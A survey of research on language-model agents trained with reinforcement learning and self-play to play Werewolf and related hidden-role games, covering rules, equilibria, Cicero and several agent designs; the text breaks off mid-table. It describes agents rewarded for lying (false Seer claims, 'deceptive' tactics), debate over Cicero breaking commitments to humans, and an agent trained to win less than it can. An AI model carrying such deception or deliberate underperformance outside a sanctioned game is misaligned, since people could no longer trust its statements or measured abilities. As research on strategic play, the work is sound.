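# Reinforcement learning and self-play for language agents in Werewolf

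## The game of Werewolf and why language models are trained to play it

Werewolf, also called Mafia, is a party game in which a few players with a secret allegiance try to outlast a larger group that does not know who they are. Dimitry Davidoff created it in 1986, according to Brand's mathematical study of the game, *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026). The game is mostly talk. Players accuse each other, defend themselves, claim roles they may not hold, and vote. Since 2023, researchers have used the game to test agents built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these agents rely only on written instructions, called a prompt. Others are trained by playing many games, and some part of the agent changes in response to the results.

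### One night and one day

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the full rules of a seven-player version. Two players are werewolves and know each other's roles. The other five form the village side: a Seer, a Doctor and three villagers without powers. Each of these five knows only their own role.

Suppose the players are numbered 0 to 6, with players 2 and 5 as werewolves, player 1 as Seer and player 6 as Doctor. The game starts at night. Player 2, the werewolf with the lower number, proposes a victim. Player 5 sees the proposal and makes the final choice, player 4. The Seer checks player 5 and learns that this player is a werewolf. The Doctor, who does not know the werewolves' target, chooses to protect itself, which the rules allow. Protecting player 4 would have kept that player alive. In the morning,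 everyone learns that player 4 is dead. Player 4 leaves immediately and may not reveal a role or share suspicions.

The six survivors now speak once each, in the order of their numbers. The Seer speaks second and has to decide whether to report what it found. If it does, the village gets a target, but the werewolves learn whom to kill next. Player 2 speaks next and can claim to be the real Seer, leaving the others with two contradictory stories and no way to check either. Then all six vote simultaneously, each for one player or for nobody. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and a random draw settles ties. Everyone sees who voted for whom, but the eliminated player's role stays secret. Nights and days alternate until both werewolves are out and the village wins, or until the werewolves equal the other remaining players in number and the werewolves win.

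*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a nine-player game with three werewolves against six players on the village's side. A Guard replaces the Doctor in protecting players, and the village also has a Witch, who can save one player and poison one. The poison lets the village kill at night, but a Witch who misjudges a player can kill someone on her own side. One Night Ultimate Werewolf is a shorter version with a single night, one discussion and one vote. Some of its roles swap players' cards during the night, so a player may finish on a different side without knowing it. Players have little information besides the discussion, so they rely mostly on it, and *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (2024) treats it as the pivotal part of a player's strategy.

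### Why the werewolves start ahead

The two sides do not have equal chances of winning. A simplified seven-player game, in which the Seer and the Doctor have no powers and the group eliminates a random player every day, shows how large the difference is.

The first night leaves six players, two of them werewolves. On day one the vote hits a werewolf with probability 2/6. If it misses, three villagers remain against two werewolves, the next night removes one more villager, and the werewolves win at two against two. If it hits, the second night leaves four players with one werewolf among them, and the vote on day two finds that werewolf with probability 1/4. Another miss leaves one villager and one werewolf after the third night, and the werewolf wins. The village therefore needs two hits in a row:

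P(village wins) = 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8 percent.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives the general rule. If *w*(*n*, *m*) is the werewolves' chance of winning at the start of a day with *n* players and *m* werewolves, then

*w*(*n*, *m*) = ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) · *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + (*m*/*n*) · *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1).

The first term covers days when the vote eliminates a villager, and the second covers days when it eliminates a werewolf. If *w* is 1 once the werewolves make up half the group and 0 once none are left, then *w*(6, 2) = 11/12, the same answer as before.

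Random elimination serves as the baseline because Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) prove in *Mafia* that a village without special roles has no better strategy. Werewolves can pass for villagers by following the same rule as them until the werewolves hold a majority, so the vote finds them no more often than chance. The village can enforce a random choice by having every player announce a number at the same time. The sum determines the victim, and the honest majority votes accordingly. The proof assumes that players can make simultaneous announcements and that nobody's manner gives them away. Language agents speak in turn and do give themselves away, so a village of them may do better or worse than the 1/12 baseline.

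The calculation also assumes that the players eliminate someone every day. Brand shows that against a single werewolf, the village does better to skip its first elimination when the number of players is even. Skipping also helps against two werewolves. If the rules let a village majority skip the elimination on day one, five players would remain after the second night, and the village's chance of winning would rise to 2/5 × 1/3, or about 13 percent.

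Special roles can greatly help the village. Braverman and colleagues find that in very large groups without these roles, the werewolves have a reasonable chance of winning when their number is about the square root of the total number of players. If the village has a single detective (another name for the Seer), the werewolves must make up a fixed fraction of all players for the game to be fair. But with only seven players, the werewolves still have the advantage even against both a Seer and a Doctor. When Xu and colleagues filled all seven seats with copies of their trained agent, the werewolves won 70 percent of games.

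A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which side the agent played. An agent that wins 30 percent of its games as the village may be as good as its opponent. Two identical agents have equal win rates only when each plays both sides and the results are averaged.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much the village's chance of winning depends on discussion. They had five kinds of agent play against the trained agent while returning an empty statement in every discussion. These silent agents won 4 to 6 percent of their games, compared with 16 to 30 percent when they could talk. The higher figures match the agents' results on the village side, so the silent villages apparently won less than 1/12 of their games despite having a Seer and a Doctor.

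### Policies, rewards and equilibria

A *policy* is the rule an agent acts by, which gives the probability of each available action in every situation. Xu and colleagues found that a prompted agent playing the Doctor protected another player on the first night with probability 0.38 and itself otherwise. It should have protected itself every time. If the werewolves choose at random among the five players on the village side, self-protection saves a life with probability 1/5. Protecting a random other player saves a life with probability only 2/3 × 1/5, or 2/15, because that player is a werewolf one time in three.

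*Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial, making actions more likely when they lead to higher *reward*, a number that scores what happened. Xu and colleagues use an *outcome reward* that gives each winner 100 points and takes 100 from each loser. They add small *step-wise rewards* for single actions, such as one point for voting for a werewolf. With an outcome reward alone, a Seer who checks the right player and reports it clearly can still be penalized because three teammates voted badly. Ye and colleagues also point out that a winning team's record contains poor moves, which training on the result would reinforce.

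Some systems begin with *behaviour cloning*, in which a model learns to imitate recorded play, such as the games of experienced human players. Training can shape a small separate network that steers the language model, or it can change the language model's own weights (the internal numbers that determine its output), which is called *fine-tuning*.

In *self-play*, the agent's opponents and teammates are copies or earlier versions of itself. As its werewolves get better at lying, its villagers get practice at catching lies, and training needs no human games. However, the agent learns to deal with its own habits rather than those of other players. Ye and colleagues report that imitation or self-play alone can produce rigid strategies. One model did well when two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one did, or more than three. *Population training* instead draws opponents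 and teammates from a varied pool. Xu and colleagues included werewolves prompted to lie low and follow others, to join actively in the hunt for werewolves, or to accuse people aggressively.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Brand derives one for Werewolf with one werewolf and one detective, counting each side as a single player. The werewolf acts like a villager by day and kills at random by night. The village's strategy relies on cryptography. All players submit messages that come out as a sorted list, so nobody can tell who sent which. The detective's message contains an encrypted order of elimination that omits the detective's own name, and the players can decrypt the next name only by working together. This keeps the village from voting out the detective without revealing to the werewolf who the detective is.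 In the smallest case, with three players and the vote first, it raises the village's chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2.

The scheme fails with more werewolves, because one can pose as the detective while another poses as a villager. Optimal play for that case is still an open problem. The seven-player game has a Seer, a Doctor and two werewolves, so programmers have no known solution to write into a prompt.

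*Exploitability* measures how much an opponent gains by knowing a strategy and playing the best reply to it. In rock-paper-scissors, if a player throws Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always throws Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of a quarter of the stake per round. No reply makes a profit against an even mix of the three, so that strategy has an exploitability of zero. A predictable first kill in Werewolf can be exploited in the same way. Xu and colleagues found that a prompted werewolf clearly favoured killing player 0 on the first night, and a Doctor who noticed this would protect player 0 every time.

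### Programs before training on language

Early Werewolf programs played a simplified game and exchanged messages from a fixed protocol instead of using natural language. By 2018, some used deep reinforcement learning. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon, a related game in which two spies hide among five players and the group votes on whom to send on missions. DeepRole tracked a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments and ruled out those that contradicted mission results. It chose its moves by counterfactual regret minimization, a procedure that replays decisions and shifts probability towards moves that would have done better. Trained only through self-play, DeepRole did better than human players online as both a teammate and an opponent, although it could neither produce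 nor understand language. Counterfactual regret minimization provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but has no such guarantee with more players, so the evidence for DeepRole's strength comes from its results in play. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) solved several simplified versions of Avalon exactly, with up to six players.

Language models made it possible for agents to play using ordinary speech. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, an agent for the negotiation board game Diplomacy, combined a learned policy that chose moves with a language model that wrote messages to fit them. The first language agents for Werewolf and Avalon mostly had no learned policy. A Werewolf agent from 2023 used handwritten rules to select relevant parts of the discussion and reflected on its past games. ReCon, built for Avalon the same year, drafted a plan from its own point of view and revised it by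 considering how the other players would see it. ReAct, a general method, had the model write its reasoning before each action. These three methods left the final choice of action to an unmodified language model.

### The case for training

Xu and colleagues found a fault in that final choice. In 100 independent games, they asked GPT-4 to work out the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. It gave the correct answer, an even random mix, every time, but its moves clearly favoured Rock. They call this *intrinsic bias*, a leaning towards certain actions that the model inherits from its training data and that correct reasoning does not remove. The same prompted agent that favoured player 0 as a victim also declined to vote, as a villager, with probability 0.69 when two players claimed to be the Seer, although at least one of them had to be lying.

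Models newer than GPT-4 have the same fault. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked newer models to answer "1" with a probability of 49 percent and got "0" nearly every time. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to agree and the other wants them to differ. In one version, the first player gets a large prize for matching on one of the two actions. In equilibrium, that player still chooses that action half the time, because the opponent also knows about the prize. The models chose it in at least 95 percent of replies, about as often as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model computed the right mix and then argued for a single action. In one, the model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium,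 then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Some remedies require no training. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random-looking string first and derive its move from that. Foster gave the models a random-number tool. When he also told them which probabilities to use, their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, where they had to choose the probabilities themselves, several models often didn't use the tool. An opponent who knew the models' habits could still earn about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six, but had no measurable gain against Haiku and Luna.

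The strongest prompted models also do well in some games of hidden information. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new card-betting games and computed exact equilibria for 27 of them. Leading models played at the equilibrium's value, while weaker ones lost to it. This is good play, but the models could still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws Rock breaks even against an opponent who mixes evenly, but loses to one who notices the pattern.

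The rock-paper-scissors test is a weaker argument for training than it was in 2024, because a model that knows the right probabilities can now use a simple tool to choose moves with those probabilities. In Werewolf, however, nobody knows the right probabilities, and reinforcement learning is meant to find good ones through play.

The other difficulty is that players in a Werewolf discussion don't choose from a list of legal moves, as they do at every turn in the betting games. Methods such as counterfactual regret minimization assign a probability to each action on a list, but the possible utterances are endless. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from bias, because an agent that plays its listed moves with the best possible probabilities can still be exploited if the list is too short. The paper illustrates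 this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that adds Spock and Lizard. A player who knows only the three original moves and chooses evenly among them would be safe in the original game. In the five-move version, Spock beats rock and scissors and loses to paper, so an opponent who always plays Spock against this player gains a third of a stake per round on average.

Moves in Werewolf include what players say. A werewolf whose partner is accused can defend the partner, change the subject or join in the accusation, and how well each works depends on the wording and on what others have already said. One approach is to narrow the choice to something a small policy can handle, such as a few statements proposed by the language model, but the best statement may not be among them. The alternative is to fine-tune the language model itself, which Xu and colleagues decided against in 2024 because of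 the data and computation it would require.

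## A trained decision module that tells the language model what to say

One way to narrow the choice is to have a policy decide only what to say, using a code with a fixed set of entries, and have a language model put it into words. Cicero worked this way in Diplomacy. Two Werewolf agents adapted the idea, one with a large table of claims about every player and the other with a list of 13 moves.

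### The precedent in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has seven players who compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, but many moves need the support of another player's unit, so players need allies.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how Cicero produces a message. A planning program uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do. It then selects an *intent*, a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is talking to. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model writes a request for that support. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or reveal too much to an enemy.

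Cicero's language model learned from human messages, each labelled with the moves it implied, from about 40,000 games. The planner learned through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. Earlier agents trained by self-play alone had developed strategies that did not fit human allies' expectations. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored an average of 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents.

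Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little to its success in Diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games among copies of Cicero in which only three of the seven could send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, whereas playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero won 20 of 24 games with human players, but only 10.9 percent of its attempts to persuade them succeeded, compared with 21.1 percent of people's attempts to persuade each other. Werewolf has no board play, so an agent could not make up for weak persuasion in the same way.

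Researchers disagree about Cicero's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues call it largely honest because it bases its messages on moves it plans to make. *AI Deception* (2023) points to games in which Cicero made commitments it never intended to keep. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76 percent of its messages to humans, about half the rate among humans. Only about half of the detections were correct. Cicero may therefore have deceived people in some games while breaking commitments less often than they did. It also recalculates its plan after every message, so it can break a promise that matched its plan when sent.

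### One turn with the Thinker

Cicero's intents describe moves, so they could not control when it asked a question, explained itself or revealed information. In Werewolf, much of the discussion is about who holds which role. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a player's next move could be predicted from the game so far, including all the speeches. A language model they fine-tuned for this task was right only 30 to 37 percent of the time, and 43 to 45 percent of the time for votes. Early speakers often name several suspects and choose between them after hearing the others. A code that recorded only intended moves would lose most of what they said.

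Wu and colleagues therefore built an agent with a richer code. The agent plays a nine-player game with three werewolves, three villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter, who can shoot someone when the werewolves kill him or the group votes him out. It has three parts. The *Listener*, a language model, turns speeches into structured facts. The *Thinker*, a separately trained network, chooses actions and the content of speeches. The *Presenter*, also a language model, writes the speeches.

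Suppose player 3 is a werewolf, with players 6 and 7 as partners. Player 8 has just claimed to be the Seer and accused player 7. The Listener first summarizes this speech in fewer than 200 words, because the full discussion can run to more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then fills in a table with a row for each player and columns for attributes such as claimed role, the Seer's checks and voting plans. Player 8's row contains "Seer" and player 7's "werewolf". The Listener records what player 8 claimed without judging whether it is true.

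The Thinker receives the tables from earlier speeches, along with the votes, deaths and other game facts. It outputs an action at night or in a vote, and a new table in the same format when it has to speak. Player 3's table might contain "Seer" for player 3, "checked and good" for player 9 and "werewolf" for player 8. The Thinker also estimates every player's true role, so its private beliefs can differ from the claims in its speech.

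The Presenter turns the table into a full speech that fits the discussion so far. The Listener then converts the speech back into a table, and a filter compares it with the original. Claims about the speaker must match the original exactly, and claims about others must be consistent with it. The filter is more lenient about anything the original left blank. If the speech fails, the Presenter tries again, and after a set number of failures the agent uses a rule-based speech.

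The Thinker is much smaller than the language models. Based on the layer sizes that Wu and colleagues list, it has about 1.4 million weights, not counting the output layers. The smallest language model they used for listening and speaking has 6 billion.

### Training on human games and self-play

The training data came from 18,800 games on Fanlang, a Chinese online Werewolf platform. Wu and colleagues recorded about 6,000 hours of speech and transcribed it with speech recognition software. GPT-3.5 converted 260,000 speeches into tables. Wu and colleagues then used the pairs of speeches and tables to train the 6-billion-parameter model for both listening, which means converting a speech into a table, and speaking, which is the reverse.

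The Thinker learned in two ways. In some training games it learned by behaviour cloning from the recorded choices of human players. In others it played for itself and learned from rewards through proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The quantity that training minimized was

*L* = *α* · *L*(imitation) + *L*(reinforcement) + *β* · *L*(roles),

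where the last term penalizes wrong guesses about players' roles. The weight *α* fell from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, so human play mattered less as the Thinker improved.

Wu and colleagues left the language models out of the self-play games. Each Thinker's table went straight to the other players, as if a Listener had already extracted it. This made the games fast enough for large-scale training, but the Thinker never learned how the wording of a speech affects its audience. To keep play from settling into a single pattern, the researchers trained a population of four agents. On average, three players in each game used the newest version and six used versions drawn from the last 500 saved. The werewolves had a separate model, which received five times as many training rounds because disguise was harder to learn.

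The reward goes far beyond winning and losing. A village player gets 2 points for a win and loses 2 for a defeat, but a Seer can earn 9 points in one day:

- 2 for claiming the role
- 2 for correctly reporting the night's check
- 2 for naming a werewolf
- 2 for voting for that werewolf
- 1 for voting as announced

These step-wise rewards encode the designers' view of good play. A Seer who stays hidden on the first day gives up several points, even in a game where hiding would help the village win.

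Werewolves are rewarded directly for deception. Each village player's model estimates the probability that a given werewolf is the Seer, and the werewolf gets four times the change in the sum of these probabilities. If five village players' models each shift 0.4 of probability from "werewolf" to "Seer", the sum rises by 2 and the werewolf gets 8 points, compared with 4 for winning the game.

Even with this incentive, the werewolves stopped claiming to be the Seer when Wu and colleagues reduced the weight on imitation to zero. Posing as an ordinary villager was easier to learn and worked better. The researchers kept a small weight on imitation to preserve the false Seer claims, so in this system those claims depended on human examples as well as reward.

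### How well it played

Wu and colleagues tested the Thinker with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as Listener and Presenter, and compared it with agents that used the same language models with prompts alone. In one set of about 600 games, the researchers drew all nine players at random from these four agents and the fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter version. The figures below are each agent's win rates overall and as a werewolf.

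| Agent | All games | As a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 33.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with Thinker | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 42.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4 with Thinker | 46.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned model with Thinker | 45.9% | 78.0% |

GPT-3.5 with the Thinker did slightly better than GPT-4 without it. GPT-4 gained less from the Thinker, and its win rate as an ordinary villager did not improve. This suggests that language models stronger than these two, which date from 2023, would gain less from the module.

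Part of the improvement came from werewolves giving themselves away less often. With the filter off, ten experienced players checked speeches for obvious errors, such as a werewolf admitting its role. With prompting alone, 67 percent of GPT-4's werewolf speeches passed, compared with 96 percent when it followed the Thinker's instructions. For GPT-3.5, the share rose only from 25 to 29 percent, because the model often revealed its role even when instructed not to.

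In another 200 games, one human played with eight trained agents. The humans won 40.5 percent of their games, while the two kinds of agent won 45.3 and 46.9 percent. With so few games, chance could account for the difference. The human players noticed that the werewolves tended to act as a group, for example by all voting for the same person. Wu and colleagues did not test one agent among eight humans. In that setting, the agent would have to follow human discussion instead of speeches by agents like itself.

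In a direct comparison of three designs, an agent with Cicero-style intents won 34.4 percent of its games, one that chose among instructions proposed by GPT-4 won 47.8 percent, and the Thinker won 53.5 percent. The results support the Thinker's richer code over Cicero-style intended moves. They are weaker evidence against choosing among proposals, because that agent was an adaptation trained only on recorded data from 1,000 games, without the self-play used to train the Thinker.

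### The 13-move agent

Xu and colleagues built a simpler agent, *Atomic*, modeled on Cicero, to compare with their own. Its policy, trained with reinforcement learning, chooses from 13 moves: do nothing, target one of the seven players, claim one of four roles, or keep its role hidden. A language model then turns the chosen move into an action or a speech.

Atomic won 27 percent of its games as the village against Xu and colleagues' main agent. The main agent, which chooses among freely written statements, won 30 percent against the same opponent. Three agents that relied on prompts won 16 to 22 percent. A trained policy choosing from a short list therefore achieved most of the improvement over prompting. The 3-point gap between the two trained agents is too small to show that free statements are better, because each figure comes from 100 games and chance alone often produces a larger gap.

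Xu and colleagues' stronger argument is that the list lacks some moves. None of the 13 reliably makes a werewolf defend an accused partner, avoid the subject or support the accusation. If the policy chooses "do not reveal role", the language model might do any of the three.

This also makes it harder for the policy to learn. Suppose that defending the partner leads to a win 20 percent of the time, avoiding the subject 30 percent and joining the accusation 40 percent. If the language model picks evenly among them, "do not reveal role" wins 30 percent of the time. The policy cannot learn to prefer joining the accusation, because none of its actions specifies that choice.

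In the Thinker's table, the werewolf can express this choice by marking its partner as good, leaving the partner's row blank, or marking the partner as a werewolf and announcing a vote. A blank row does not guarantee silence about the partner, because the filter gives the Presenter some freedom there. Even if each of the eight other players could only be marked "good", marked "werewolf" or left blank, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, possible tables.

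### What the table leaves out

Wu and colleagues report that their categories cover 96 percent of the information extracted from the human speeches. That figure includes the 16 percent they classed as irrelevant, so about 80 percent fell into categories about the game, such as roles, checks or votes.

The table can record "is a werewolf" separately from "might be a werewolf", but it has no column for reasons. If a player says that player 8 is suspicious because he defended player 7 before the vote and changed sides afterwards, the table records only that player 8 might be a werewolf. The Thinker therefore cannot evaluate other players' arguments or choose its own. The Presenter has to invent the reasons, and no part of the training rewards it for convincing anyone. The table also omits questions and hypothetical arguments, which are common in the human games.

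The categories are also specific to one version of the game, since the table and the reward both refer to the Witch's potions and the Hunter's shot. A new role would need new columns and rewards, and the Thinker would have to learn to use them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may not transfer to other tasks. In a later tournament by Ye and colleagues, an agent of this type won 55 percent of its games on average, compared with 61 percent for their fine-tuned language model.

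But the table has practical advantages. A small network can play a huge number of games without waiting for a language model, and a developer can swap in a better language model without retraining the network. Each table also records what the agent meant to claim. A developer can find deliberate lies by comparing that record with the agent's private estimates of the players' roles.

Developers can also train a decision-making agent to reach a chosen win rate rather than the highest possible one. DVM, a Werewolf framework from 2025, divides its agent into a Predictor, a Decider and a Discussor. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward tied to the target win rate, so that computer games can have opponents of adjustable difficulty. An agent with a target of 40 percent misses it by winning either 20 or 60 percent of its games. The agent's win rate therefore shows how well it meets its target,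 which may be far below the best it could do.

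## Learning when to be honest and when to deceive in One Night Ultimate Werewolf

In *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, from May 2024, a policy steers a language model with a code of six entries, much shorter than the Thinker's table. Each entry is an instruction to give evidence, accuse someone or defend someone, either honestly or deceptively. Deceiving is therefore a separate action, and researchers can count how often an agent takes it. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, both from late 2023, so their win rates are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

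### Cards that change hands at night

The five-player version of One Night Ultimate Werewolf uses eight role cards: two Werewolves, two Villagers, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker and an Insomniac. Each player gets one card and the other three go into a pool, so a game can start with two werewolves, one or none. The roles then act in a fixed order:

- The Werewolves learn who their partner is.
- The Seer looks at one player's card or at two cards in the pool.
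- The Robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new card.
- The Troublemaker may swap two other players' cards without looking at them.
- The Insomniac checks its own card at the end of the night.

Players belong to the side of the card they hold in the morning, whatever they did at night.

In one test game, player 1 starts as the Robber, player 2 as the Insomniac, player 3 as the Seer, player 4 as the only Werewolf and player 5 as the Troublemaker. The Seer checks player 4 and sees the Werewolf card. The Robber then swaps cards with player 4 and becomes the Werewolf, and the Troublemaker swaps the cards of players 2 and 3. In the morning, player 3 remembers seeing the Werewolf card at player 4, but player 1 now holds it. Player 4 still believes it is the Werewolf, although it now holds the Robber's card and wins if the group votes out player 1.

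The players speak in three rounds and then vote once, simultaneously, so a lie only has to be believed for one discussion. Whoever gets the most votes dies, and in a tie all the tied players die. If nobody gets more than one vote, everyone survives. The village wins if at least one werewolf dies, even if villagers die too.

### A three-player game without discussion

The researchers analysed a smaller game mathematically. Players 1 and 2 start as werewolves and player 3 as the Robber, and all three can work out who started with which card. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In this version, the game is a draw if each player gets one vote.

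The analysis looks for *perfect Bayesian equilibria*. These are Nash equilibria in which players also update their beliefs by the laws of probability and, at every point in the game, choose the best action given those beliefs.

Suppose there is no discussion and the Robber always swaps roles with one of the two werewolves, chosen with equal probability. Player 2 expects player 1 to vote for it. If the Robber swapped with player 2, players 1 and 3 are now the werewolves. Both vote for player 2, who loses whatever it does. If the Robber swapped with player 1, player 3 votes for player 1. Player 2 then wins by also voting for player 1, but only draws by voting for player 3. Player 2 should therefore vote for player 1, and by the same reasoning, player 1 should vote for player 2.

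Only the Robber knows where the cards are. It joins the vote against the player it swapped with, who is now the only player on the village side. That player dies, and the Robber wins as a werewolf. In this equilibrium, the Robber wins every game and each original werewolf wins half of them.

The Robber would also win by keeping its card, because the werewolves couldn't rule out a swap and would still vote for each other, so one of them would die. But if they knew it had kept its card, both would vote for the Robber instead.

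### How discussion changes the odds

Now suppose the Robber speaks before the vote. Afterwards, the werewolves believe with probability *α* that it kept its card, with probability *β* that it swapped with player 1, and with probability *γ* that it swapped with player 2. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* gives an equilibrium of the vote in which each original werewolf votes for the Robber with probability

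*q* = (1 − 2*α*) / 2*α*

and otherwise votes for the other original werewolf. This equilibrium exists only when *α* is between 1/4 and 1/2, with some further limits on *γ*.

The Robber loses if both werewolves vote for it, which has probability *q*². It wins if they vote for each other, and in half of the cases where only one votes for the Robber. Its chance of winning is therefore (1 − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), or 1 − *q*, and its expected payoff is 1 − *q* − *q*². These odds don't depend on what the Robber did at night.

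The table shows the results when the werewolves consider both swaps equally likely. The last column assumes that their beliefs match how the Robber really behaves.

| Belief that the Robber kept its card (*α*) | Chance that each original werewolf votes for the Robber (*q*) | Robber wins | Each original werewolf wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 2/5 | 1/4 | 75% | 27% |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 50% | 33% |
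| 1/4 | 1 | 0% | 63% |

Oddly, the werewolves vote for the Robber more often when they are less sure that the Robber kept its card. This happens because, in this equilibrium, each werewolf's voting probabilities must make the other indifferent between its two possible votes. When a swap is more likely, voting for the other werewolf becomes more attractive, so that werewolf has to vote for the Robber more often to offset this.

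The Robber does best when *α* is 1/2, so whatever it did at night, it should convince the werewolves that there is an even chance it kept its card. A player who starts on the village side can therefore gain by misleading others. But even if the Robber persuades them perfectly, its chance of winning only returns to the 100 percent it had without discussion. Discussion can lower each original werewolf's chance of winning from 50 to 25 percent or raise it to 63 percent.

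This analysis takes the werewolves' beliefs as given and solves only the vote, without explaining which statements would produce those beliefs. A werewolf who understands the game knows that the Robber wants it to believe the chances are even, whatever happened, so it has a reason to ignore what the Robber says. If everyone ignores the discussion, the equilibrium without discussion still holds.

The game also has other equilibria. Suppose the Robber always keeps its card and both werewolves always vote for it. The werewolves are certain to win, and the Robber gets two votes whatever it does at night, so no player can do better by changing strategy. Even without discussion, the Robber may therefore win every game or lose every game, depending on which equilibrium the players settle on. The mixed votes in the middle rows of the table are also unstable. If one werewolf becomes slightly more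 likely to vote for the Robber than the formula requires, the other does best to vote for the Robber every time. The analysis shows that beliefs can decide the game, but it does not give a single value for discussion.

### Six tactics, one per turn

In the five-player game, the researchers used the language model to infer beliefs and generate speech, and trained a policy to choose a discussion tactic. *Evidence* offers information about the game. *Accusation* claims that someone has a certain role or took a certain action, which can force that player to reveal information in reply. *Defence* answers an accusation against the speaker or someone else. Each tactic has an honest version, consistent with what the speaker knows or believes, and a deceptive version that contradicts it.

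Suppose the Seer in the example game has just accused player 4, and it is now the turn of player 1, the Robber who has become a werewolf. The language model first writes down its guess of every player's role, including its own. A second model then converts the discussion and these guesses into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents their meaning. The policy uses this list to estimate how well each of the six tactics would work and selects the best.

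If the policy selects deceptive evidence, the language model is instructed to give misleading information that contradicts the information it has. The prompt also includes instructions to persuade the other players and get them to reveal their real night actions. The model writes its private reasoning and then a speech of fewer than 50 words. For example, Player 1 might claim to be a Villager who saw nothing. The language model chooses its night actions and vote without the policy.

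No filter compares these speeches with the policy's choice, as one does for the Thinker's, so the system does not detect when the language model does not follow an instruction to deceive.

### Learning from recorded games

The researchers trained the policy on a fixed set of recorded games instead of through self-play, because games between language models were too slow. To make the recordings, they had GPT-4 play 40 role assignments three times each, choosing its own tactics. The 120 games contain 1,800 speaking turns. The reward depends only on the result: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

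The training method is *conservative Q-learning*. It trains a network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *z*), the future reward from using tactic *z* in situation *s*. For each recorded turn, it minimizes

*L* = *ρ* · [log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *z*′) − *Q*(*s*, *z*)] + ½ · [*Q*(*s*, *z*) − target]²

where *z* is the tactic GPT-4 used and the sum runs over all six tactics *z*′. The target is the reward for the turn plus the estimated value of the player's next turn, slightly discounted. The second term moves the estimate towards this target, as in ordinary Q-learning.

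A network that learns from recordings may overrate a tactic that GPT-4 rarely used in a given situation, and no new games will correct the mistake. The first term counters this by raising the value of the recorded tactic relative to the other five, so the policy avoids tactics that have little support in the recordings.

Behaviour cloning minimizes this same term. The researchers set *ρ* to 4, which makes the term's coefficient eight times that of the second term, the only one that depends on winning. Training therefore strongly favours choosing tactics as GPT-4 did.

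Training took about two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card, while a single five-player game with GPT-4 cost about a dollar. The number of recordings is small for the amount of training. Over 100 rounds of 5,000 updates, each on 32 turns, the network saw each turn nearly 9,000 times on average, so it may have partly memorized which turns came from winning games instead of learning when a tactic works.

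### How well the trained agent played

The researchers compared the trained agent with several untrained ones, in 30 games per test. The simplest, ReAct, reasons before it acts. Another, *Belief*, also guesses every player's role before speaking but has no tactics. Two more use the six tactics. In one, the language model chooses among them, and in the other, the choice is random.

In the three-player game, the researchers measured *NashConv*, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching alone to its best reply. It is zero at an equilibrium. ReAct agents were further from equilibrium with discussion than without it. Letting the language model choose a tactic brought agents closer, and the trained policy brought them even closer.

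However, a low NashConv does not necessarily mean good play. Agents based on Gemini had a lower NashConv than those based on GPT-4 because both werewolves more often voted for the Robber, who then could not do better by changing strategy. This puts the players close to the equilibrium in which the Robber always loses, where the Robber's skill in discussion has little effect on the score.

The researchers tested the agents in two five-player games with fixed roles and night actions, the example above and an easier game in which the werewolf keeps its card. Every player on a side used the same kind of agent. The village won most often with the trained policy, whichever agent played the werewolf. The policy also helped the werewolf, but less, which the researchers suggest is because werewolves already win often.

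The broadest test put one agent in seat 3 of an ordinary five-player game, where it could have any role. The other four players were Belief agents. The tested agent always ran on Gemini, although the policy had learned from GPT-4's games.

| Agent in seat 3 | Win rate with Gemini players | Win rate with GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|
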